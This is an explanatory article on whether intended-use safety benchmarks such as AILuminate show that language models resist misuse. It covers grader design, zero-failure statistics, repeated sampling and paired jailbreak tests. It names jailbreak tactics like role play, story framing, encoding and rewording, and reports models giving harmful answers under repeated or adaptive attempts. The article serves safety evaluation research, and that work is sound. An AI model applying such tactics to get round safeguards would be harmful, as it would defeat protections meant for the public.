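# Does testing an AI model with intended-use prompts show that it is safe against misuse?

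## What an intended-use safety test measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and produce text in response to a user's input, called a prompt. Those collections contain much about poisons, explosives, fraud and hacking, so a model can learn things that would help someone do harm. Developers train their models to decline requests for such help. To check whether the training works, testers ask a model dangerous questions and count the answers it should not have given.

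An intended-use test is the simplest kind of safety test. Testers use the model in its ordinary product setting and ask it dangerous questions directly, without disguising them or trying to get around a refusal. Then they score the answers.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as opposed to harm caused by accident or by the model's own error. The British government's AI Security Institute describes its testing for misuse as "assessing how AI can meaningfully assist actors in causing harm", and focuses on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, where the damage could be largest. How much a test built from plain requests reveals about people with such aims depends on what the testers test and how.

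### The model and the system around it

A language model on its own is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software to run it. Most people use a model only through a product in which the developer has added other components. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that builds standard tests for AI, separates the two in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. "Bare models" have nothing outside them filtering prompts or responses. "AI systems" may combine one or more models with guardrails, filters and other moderation.

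A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, and safeguards come in layers. The innermost is refusal training, which changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline harmful requests. The developer can add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Input and output filters check what the user sends and what the model is about to send back. After release, the developer can also monitor use and ban accounts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* also mentions watermarks and provenance tags, which help investigators once something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering defence-in-depth. If a harmful request gets past one layer, the next may still stop it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*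 applies the term "misuse safeguards" to the technical measures that developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

Developers often offer one model in several forms, such as an app, an interface for programmers (an API) or downloadable weights, and each has its own safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but no outside filter. Differences in safeguards can change test results. On the English results page of the MLCommons benchmark, Mistral Large 24.11 gets a grade of Fair through the API and Good with a filter on its outputs. Ministral 8B, a smaller model from the same company, shows the same improvement.

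A grade therefore applies only to the configuration of the model that was tested. MLCommons requires a developer who advertises a result to sell the same weights, system prompt and safety features that the testers used. If the developer changes the system prompt, the product counts as untested.

### AILuminate v1.0, step by step

That benchmark, AILuminate v1.0, is a good example because its makers have documented it at length. An MLCommons working group built it with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean nonprofit (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). It applies to general-purpose chatbots.

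The working group began with a written standard defining bad answers in 12 hazard categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive), suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. In most of the crime and weapons categories, an answer may describe the subject but violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses the act. Generic information that a search engine would return is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent. An answer that combines available facts into a plan for a crime is unacceptable even if the user has shown no bad intent.

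Three outside suppliers then produced 24,000 prompts. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can ask for the practice set, but MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that nobody can tune a model to it.

The suppliers wrote AILuminate's prompts as two imagined users, or personas, with about half the prompts for each. The naive user is malicious or vulnerable and asks directly. The knowledgeable user has a basic grasp of how AI safety works and adds misleading context, such as a false claim about their profession. Ghosh and colleagues state that neither persona represents an expert attacker who reworks prompts based on the model's responses.

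The test itself is short. Software sends one prompt in American English, records one response and moves on. Nobody follows up, argues or rephrases.

A person or model, called the grader, then labels each response as violating (harmful) or not. Human grading of 12,000 responses per system would be slow and hard to repeat, so AILuminate uses a panel of language models and combines their verdicts with a fixed rule. MLCommons tuned some of these models on answers labelled by a majority vote of three people. It does not disclose which models are on the panel. A developer who had the grader could use it as an output filter and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe. The designers also made the grader strict, so it misses few violating answers but flags many harmless ones.

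A system's score, S, is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. Except for the top grade, the grade depends on the ratio of S to a reference score. For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small open models (under 15 billion parameters, with downloadable weights) and uses the worse of their two scores. MLCommons' *Claude 3.5 Haiku 20241022 (API)*, the report page for one tested model, gives the edges of the grade bands as percentages for each hazard, and the right-hand column below shows those for indiscriminate weapons.

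| Grade | Violating answers, relative to the reference | Violating answers on indiscriminate weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | fixed limit of 0.1%, whatever the reference | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to half | up to 12.2% |
| Good | half to one and a half times | 12.2% to 36.6% |
| Fair | one and a half to three times | 36.6% to 73.2% |
| Poor | three times or more | above 73.2% |

The grade boundaries imply a reference score of 24.4% on weapons. A system could give violating answers to 120 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and still rate Very Good in that category, and with 350 it could still rate Good. The strict grader inflates these counts for both the reference models and the system under test, so the true numbers are probably lower. But "Good" means about as safe as the best small open models of the day, and MLCommons warns on the results page that it does not mean "risk free". In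 the English results, no system reached Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated Very Good overall, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated Good, and OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons included as a control, rated Poor.

Ghosh and colleagues, who built the test, write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), who built a test of deliberate attacks on top of AILuminate v1.0, call its results "system-level indicators, not guarantees" in *AILuminate Security*. MLCommons says on another results page that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad score exposes a weakness but a good one shows only that the testers found no critical weakness. The score is also noisy because the prompts are only a sample of the unlimited number possible, a model may answer the same prompt differently when asked again, and the grader errs often enough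 that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of the earlier 2024 version, 0.5, had already listed problems that could lead people to "a false sense of safety".

### Three claims a good score may support

A reader who sees "Very Good" beside a product's name may take it to support any of three claims:

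1. The model usually refuses plain requests.
2. Ordinary users are unlikely to meet harmful content.
3. A determined person cannot get harmful help from the model.

The test comes close to measuring the first claim, but only under its own conditions: one prompt, one answer, 12 categories, one configuration and one language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. Safety training rarely covers other languages either, so refusals in English are weak evidence about refusals in Hausa or Khmer.

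The second claim also depends on an inference from the test prompts to what people really type. MLCommons commissioned its prompts from contractors rather than collecting them from real conversations, which privacy would have made almost impossible. The inference is still fairly sound. Most people seldom ask a chatbot for anything in the 12 categories, so a system that does well on a test made up entirely of such prompts should do even better in ordinary use. The inference is weakest for long conversations, because a single-turn test cannot detect problems that build up over many turns.

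The dispute is about the third claim. The intended-use test stops at the first refusal, but someone who wants harmful help has no reason to stop there. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that an expert who attacked a specific model with adaptive techniques "would achieve a substantially higher unsafe rate". MLCommons likewise warns in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that systems which perform well "when used as intended" can fail under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that safety performance dropped in every model that testers attacked with known methods.

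A reader can easily mistake the first claim for the third. AILuminate's imagined users are often malicious, so a good grade on "indiscriminate weapons" can seem to mean protection against people who want to build them. Goel and colleagues link these personas to "foreseeable misuse", the misuse that a maker ought to anticipate. MLCommons also designed the overall grade to help people without technical training answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" That grade is a single word on a five-step scale, so it leaves out the sentence about expert attackers.

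### What these tests are good for

Intended-use tests are close to the right tool for measuring accidental harm. A person in distress who asks about self-harm, or a pensioner who asks where to put their savings, would ask directly, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. AILuminate covers both cases, counting an answer as violating if it encourages self-injury or gives financial advice without a disclaimer.

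Intended-use tests also let a developer compare versions of a model. By running the same prompts through the same grader before and after a change, the developer can see whether the change made the answers worse, and in which category. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the main uses of the benchmark, along with setting a baseline and a target. Comparing companies is harder. On HELM Safety, another standard suite of tests, Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, probably too close together for the suite to distinguish them meaningfully. Companies can also opt out, and MLCommons lists a preview version of xAI's Grok 3 and a Tencent model among the systems whose providers forbade testing or asked it to leave out the results.

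A third use is measuring over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Measuring it requires harmless prompts in an ordinary setting, such as the XSTest set included in HELM Safety. AILuminate's score alone cannot reveal over-refusal, because a system that refused every prompt would give no violating answers and would be rated Excellent. MLCommons discourages this with a rule that developers may not tune a system to refuse the tested topics wholesale. A model can also give an acceptable answer because it misunderstood the request. In a pilot study with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models looked "safe by accident" for this reason.

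Once the prompts and the grader exist, a run needs no human testers, which lowers its cost, and anyone with access can repeat it. Tests that rely on people are much harder to repeat. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a tester's expertise, mood and rapport with teammates can all affect the outcome, making studies difficult to compare. Fixed question sets are vulnerable to what CSET calls "teaching to the test", a problem that AILuminate's secret prompts partly address.

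### The vocabulary of deliberate attack

To examine the third claim, testers have to act as attackers. Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, contrasts this with standard testing, in which developers choose prompts that resemble those the product will receive in use. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, they choose the prompts most likely to make the product fail.

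| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A statement of who might misuse the model, with what skill, access, time and money | One person with no scientific training, a free account and a month to spare |
| Jailbreak | User input designed to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block | A user presents a forbidden question as part of a story |
| Universal jailbreak | One jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so that people can reuse it | The same framing gets answers to most of a long list of weapons questions |
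| Static attack | An attack fixed in advance, which does not change in response to the model's replies | Testers send the same 50 prepared prompts to every model |
| Adaptive attack | An attack that the attacker revises in the light of the replies until it works or the budget runs out | A tester reads each refusal, rewords the request and tries again |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the attacker gets harmful help | 3 of 100 attempts succeed, a rate of 3% per attempt |
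| Uplift | How much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm above what other available tools allow | Novices with a chatbot complete a planning exercise more often than novices with only a search engine |

A jailbreak can succeed without providing any uplift, for example when the output contains only what a library would have supplied. Goel and colleagues quote a forthcoming revision of an international standard on AI terminology, according to which nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely, but developers can reduce how often they occur and how much damage they do.

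Attacks that adapt to a model can be much more effective than static ones. PRISM Eval, a testing company, ran an exploratory study for AILuminate in which software revised its prompts step by step against a target model. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Techniques that worked on one system were also often less effective on another, so a fixed list of attacks may miss the one that a particular model is weak against.

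Attack success rates need the most care. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe that jailbreak success varies with the threat model, the number of attempts allowed, the grader and the defences in place. It matters just as much whether the rate is calculated per attempt or per goal. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 10 harmful goals, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, with at least one success on 8 of the goals. The attack success rate is then 2% per attempt and 80% per goal. The per-goal rate is the relevant one for estimating the risk from someone willing to make 100 attempts at one of those goals.

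## What a passed test can prove: the statistics and the logic

If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably low, and the more prompts were tested, the lower it is likely to be. But the rate may still be above zero, because the testers have seen only a sample. If it is, someone who tries often enough is likely to get a failure.

### Zero failures in n prompts

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of all prompts of some kind, and testers draw n prompts of that kind at random. The model passes each prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 100 prompts in a test 37% of the time, so passing them all cannot rule out that rate.

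To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves open, set the probability of a clean result to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would produce no failures. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound, and the shortcut the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes this rule as the one regulators expect for a side effect that no trial participant had.

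A run of 1,200 prompts without a failure shows a failure rate below 0.25%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A system that gave no violating answers to AILuminate's 1,000 weapons prompts would have shown only that its rate was below 0.3%, while the grade Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%.

Such tests can detect common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how likely a model is to pass several public test sets despite having a given failure rate. A model that failed on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If it failed on one prompt in 1,000, that chance would be 59%. Kaur argues that critics are therefore wrong to call safety benchmarks worthless, but also that larger benchmarks would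 not be enough for the rarest harms. For any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur does not claim that any weapons category has a rate that low, but says developers would need another kind of evidence for one that did.

The bound also covers only failures the grader notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, tells readers who see a claim of "zero events" to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, 1,200 prompts with no detected failures put the true failure rate below 0.5% rather than 0.25%.

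### The chance of a harmful answer in k tries

The same algebra gives the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each try has a probability p of getting a harmful answer, all k tries come to nothing with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.25%, the highest rate consistent with 1,200 clean prompts, this chance is about 22% for 100 tries and 92% for 1,000.

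| Prompts passed without a failure | Highest failure rate left open (95% bound) | Chance of a harmful answer in 100 tries at that rate | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 22% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But if the true rate equals the bound, the chance of a harmful answer within another n tries is 95% by definition, whatever the value of n. A clean test therefore gives little assurance about a person who tries as often as the testers did. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that attackers can automate thousands of tries. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report results at that number.

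### When the tries are not alike

Both formulas assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to fail, but neither assumption holds exactly.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,200 prompts then carry about as much information as 350 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.25% to roughly 0.85%.

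Published results do not always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur gives the example of the model card, or technical summary, for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four harmful cases. The card gives only the number of prompts that led to a harmful answer, so a reader cannot work out the rate per answer.

Failure rates also differ between requests, so putting an average rate into the formula can overstate how many requests will eventually get a harmful answer. For example, two models could both fail 0.25% of the time on average, but the first has a 0.25% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, while the second always fails on the same 0.25% of requests and never on the rest. After 1,000 tries at each request, the first model will have given a harmful answer to about 92% of the requests, and the second to only 0.25%.

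Using a separate rate for each request creates the opposite error. Feng and colleagues made 100 disguised attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then predicted the share of requests that would get a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. When they used each request's observed rate in the formula, the prediction missed by 12 percentage points on average and was almost always too low, mainly because a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts none in 1,000 either. They cut the average error to 1.7 points by fitting a curve to the spread of rates across requests, but warn that the curve may not hold for a different set of requests.

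### The same request, 100 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta. On a single try, none of their three automatic graders found a harmful answer. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, keeping the wording the same and using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

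| Grader | Requests with a harmful answer in 1 try | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check (any answer without a listed refusal phrase counts) | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring rules | 0% | 50% |
| Informal inspection by a person | not reported | about 42% |

The keyword check counted incoherent text as a success if it contained no refusal, which explains much of the gap between 100% and 42%. The lowest figure is the most believable, although it comes from one person's judgement without written criteria.

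A rough calculation shows why the single-try test missed the problem. If all 50 requests had the same failure rate, a rate of about 0.5% per answer would produce harmful answers to 42% of them within 100 tries. A model with that rate would pass a test of 50 prompts, with one try each, about three times out of four. Nguyen and colleagues studied one old, small model without outside filters and ran the experiment once, so the 42% figure can't be applied to current products.

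Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 plain harmful requests to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times. The share rose from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five.

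Part of this rise may come from grader errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would mark about 40% of goals as successes after 50 tries, even if every answer were harmless. After 10,000 tries, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of goals as successes. Testers who sample this heavily need a far more accurate grader than those who take one answer per prompt.

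Lowering temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, does not eliminate failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each safety prompt 100 times and found a failure rate of about 5.5% at a temperature of zero and 7.6% at 1. For a single prompt, the temperature can determine whether testers see any failures. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), one prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

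### Average and worst case

Real attackers have no reason to choose their prompts the way testers do, whereas the attacker imagined so far only asks the testers' questions again and again.

An intended-use test estimates the average failure rate across the kind of prompts the testers sampled. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the risk of misuse depends on the highest failure rate for any single prompt, which can be far above the average. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request except those with one peculiar framing, which occurs in one prompt in a billion. The chance that 1,200 random prompts include that framing is less than one in 800,000, so the model will almost certainly pass the test, but someone who discovers the framing will get an answer every time.

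Kaur states formally that a clean result on prompts from one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another, because all the failures may occur on prompts that testers almost never sample but an attacker almost always uses. Testers also cannot check every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^94 prompts that are just 20 fragments long.

Failure rates vary sharply between prompts, even when nobody is attacking the model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ordinary ways that kept roughly the same meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Testers who used the original wording would have concluded that Phi-4 almost always refuses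 that request. A user who knew nothing about jailbreaks could have found the worst wording by rephrasing the request a couple of dozen times.

### What one failure proves

In the strict sense, a model is safe against misuse only if no prompt an attacker might find gets a harmful answer. One confirmed harmful answer therefore disproves the claim, while no number of refusals can prove it. If a model gives harmful help to someone who simply asks, testers don't need a jailbreak to show that its safeguards are inadequate for that request.

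Few people would hold a product to the strict form, though, and a single failure is weaker evidence about how often a model fails. Kaur compares a clean result with a single harmful answer on a 520-prompt test. Suppose a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. One harmful answer also lowers it, to about 13%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. For rarer failures, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 43%, while one harmful answer raises it to 61%.

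Whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all is a separate question. One harmful answer that other testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that it can. But a test of any feasible size that finds no harmful answer provides almost no evidence that it can't, since a model that can give the answer but rarely does would also pass.

Nazeri and colleagues use this asymmetry. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt. Their software searches for harmful answers to one fixed prompt and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the true chance of a harmful answer to that prompt, however many the search missed. If the search finds nothing, the minimum is zero, which doesn't show that the model is safe on that prompt.

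### Forecasting rare failures

If the worst prompt matters most, testers might try to estimate how bad it is from the prompts they have. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made the main attempt in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful output, instead of marking it as passed or failed. Two prompts that both led to refusals may differ greatly in that probability, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't record the difference.

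The forecast works in four steps:

1. Measure the probability p of a harmful output for each test prompt, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each of these into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts one would have to draw, on average, to meet one that bad. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, predicts a roughly straight line for many kinds of data.
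4. Extend the line to a larger number of prompts and convert the score back into a probability.

With 1,000 prompts, for example, testers can see how the probability grows from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000, then extend the trend to estimate it for the worst in 100,000.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in their test of the worst prompt, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were so small that this came to less than two percentage points. The dangerous error is a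 forecast that is too low, which happened 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

To save computing time, most of these experiments measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, and ignored every other way of giving the same help. Angell and colleagues avoid this shortcut by using importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed product.

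The source of the test prompts is a larger problem, which better estimates of each prompt's risk do not solve. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Their method can predict the worst of 100,000 prompts from one generator, but not the worst prompt that a skilled person could write. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular products receive billions of prompts a day.

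Jones and colleagues also discuss the alternative of searching for failures directly. They object that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. The first objection is reasonable for accidents but much weaker for misuse, because an attacker deliberately looks for prompts that nobody would find by chance.

### The missing premise

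Passing an intended-use test could still support a conclusion about misuse if a further premise linked the tested prompts to an attacker's prompts. There are several candidate premises, some more plausible than others.

One premise is that people who misuse models write prompts much like the testers' prompts. This is probably true of some of them, such as a curious teenager who asks once and gives up, and for these people the 3/n bound is informative. It is false of anyone who keeps going after a refusal. Data to test the premise are scarce. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so outsiders cannot check how closely the test prompts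 resemble it.

Another candidate is that a model's refusals depend on what someone wants and not on how they phrase it. Kaur calls this structural safety, in contrast to behavioural safety, the refusal of particular formulations. If a model had structural safety, a test of one wording would cover the others. Angell and colleagues' rewording results are strong evidence against it in the models they examined. A newer model might come closer, but its developer could show this only by varying the wording, which goes beyond a plain test.

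A developer might instead limit the number of tries, for instance by banning accounts that send many suspicious requests. This is more plausible for a product on the developer's own servers, where it would make the right-hand columns of the table above less alarming. It fails for downloadable weights, because nobody can stop a person from running their own copy a million times. Even on a server, the limit's effectiveness depends on how quickly the developer detects abuse and how easily a banned user can return, and an intended-use test doesn't measure either.

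The premise might also be that the model contains no dangerous knowledge, so no wording could extract any. That is plausible for weak models but less so for strong ones. Refusals cannot establish it, since a model may refuse whether or not it is able to answer.

A mathematical proof covering every prompt would make all these premises unnecessary. Engineers have such proofs for some simpler systems, but Nazeri and colleagues judge that existing methods do not readily extend to language models, which are too large and unpredictable. The guarantee they offer covers one prompt at a time.

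Without a proof, the most direct evidence about an attacker's search comes from people who carry one out. Kaur shows that even a failed attempt can provide far more evidence than a long list of plain prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. On Kaur's figures for rare failures, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. The calculation counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. It also requires evidence that the team is good enough. To get that evidence, Kaur recommends running the same attack on a model already known to be unsafe, and notes that almost no laboratory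 reports how often its attackers succeed in such a test.

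## The same requests asked plainly and under attack

In a paired test, testers give the same model the same harmful requests twice, first plainly and then in a form meant to get around a refusal. If one grader scores both sets of answers, any difference in the results should come from the form of the requests. Comparing an intended-use test with an unrelated adversarial test is much less informative, because the two usually differ in topic, model and grader as well.

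### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft paired test, the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark v0.5. Goel and colleagues sent 39 text models 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's practice set, covering all 12 hazard categories. They then used software to rewrite every prompt with each tactic in a set of publicly known jailbreaks, such as role play, misdirection and encoding, and sent the rewritten prompts to the same models. Both rounds used the same grader, the same standard for a harmful answer and the same five grades.

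Each attack was a single static message, and Goel and colleagues left out methods that use heavy computation to search for a prompt that works on a particular model. The plain requests were also slightly adversarial, because AILuminate's "knowledgeable" persona adds misleading context to some of them. Both choices probably make the measured difference smaller than the difference between truly plain requests and serious attacks.

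Even so, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. The table shows the overall result and five of the 12 categories.

| Hazard | Acceptable answers, plain | Acceptable answers, under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.51 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 82.26% | 59.99% | 22.27 |
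| Violent crimes | 75.18% | 55.85% | 19.33 |
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 |
| All 12 categories | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 |

Thirty-five of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than on plain requests, and none got a higher one. Twenty-nine dropped by one grade and six by two. Three systems earned Very Good on plain requests, but none did better than Good under attack.

Goel and colleagues chose the systems from the 100 highest-ranked open-weight models on a public leaderboard in August 2025, skipping any that failed to run. They published the results without naming the systems, so nobody can use v0.5 to look up a product. The results also don't cover the closed products that most people use, whose developers can add filters outside the model.

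A smaller experiment with five models that accept images produced a larger fall, from 83.25% to 57.98%, but it used only two tactics. One tactic worked every time on one model and never on another.

MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate grader, more kinds of attack and a public leaderboard, according to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In June 2026 its AILuminate page still listed only the v0.5 draft.

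### The resilience gap

Goel and colleagues call the fall in the score the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers to plain requests − share of acceptable answers under attack

For indiscriminate weapons, the gap is 79.90 − 56.38, or about 23.5 percentage points. Out of every 100 weapons prompts, the average system gave harmful answers to about 20 when the testers asked plainly and to about 44 when they used a jailbreak tactic, roughly twice as many.

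Readers need the plain score to interpret the gap. A fall from 99% to 79% and a fall from 60% to 40% are both gaps of 20 points, but the first multiplies harmful answers by 21 and the second only by 1.5. A model can also have a small gap because it already did badly on the plain requests. Sexual content has the smallest gap in the table and the lowest share of acceptable answers, with or without attacks.

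The resilience gap also averages over all the tactics, but an attacker can keep using the one that works. Suppose a model answers every plain request acceptably, and testers try 20 tactics, one of which always works while the rest never do. The gap is only five points, yet anyone who knows the working tactic gets harmful help every time. The real tactics differed widely. Almost every one lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 points, and almost every one also made at least one system safer. Goel and colleagues say the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics", and they do not offer the score as an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

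### What grader errors do to the gap

The v0.5 grader is a single language model with written instructions. Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 items with known correct labels, rewritten with the attack tactics. The grader labeled 17.1% of the harmful answers acceptable and 29.7% of the acceptable ones harmful. They chose it because the other four candidates had a worse balance of errors, including one that labeled 84.8% of harmful answers acceptable.

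It may seem that such errors cancel out in a paired test, because the same grader scores both halves. To see whether they do, let s be the true share of acceptable answers, a the share of harmful answers that the grader passes and b the share of acceptable answers that it flags. The measured share is then

m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If a and b are the same for both halves, the measured fall equals the true fall multiplied by 1 − a − b. With the v0.5 error rates this factor is 0.53, so the measured fall of 20 points would correspond to a true fall of about 37 points.

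But the grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of acceptable answers on plain prompts than on attacked ones. If it had flagged 29.7% of them on plain prompts, even a perfect model would have scored 70.3%, yet the average system scored 79.89%. The difference is plausible, since an answer in the voice of a fictional villain may look harmful even when it contains nothing useful.

If false alarms are more common under attack, the gap looks larger than it is. If the measured error rates apply to the attacked half, the true share of acceptable answers there was about 81%, not 60%. The true share for plain requests depends on the false-alarm rate for those requests, which Goel and colleagues do not report. The next table shows the gap for several possible values of that rate, assuming the grader passes 17.1% of harmful answers in both halves.

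| Acceptable plain answers wrongly flagged | True share acceptable, plain | True share acceptable, under attack | True gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 81% | about 0 |
| 10% | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| 15% | 92% | 81% | 12 |
| 20% | almost 100% | 81% | 19 |

This correction is rough, because error rates from 921 items may not hold for all 39 systems. But it shows that the headline figure of 20 points is not a reliable estimate of the attacks' effect, and that grader error could in principle explain most of it. Grader error remains a possible explanation even though no system scored better under attack, because a consistently biased grader would also push every score the same way. For the image models, Goel and colleagues checked the grader only on plain prompts, so neither experiment has grader error rates for both plain and attack prompts.

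MLCommons describes the error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". A better paired test would have people label a sample of answers from each half and use those labels to correct each half's score separately. Until MLCommons does this, the main reason to trust v0.5's finding that known jailbreaks make open-weight models less safe is that other experiments, with other graders, found the same thing.

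### One request against ten attempts

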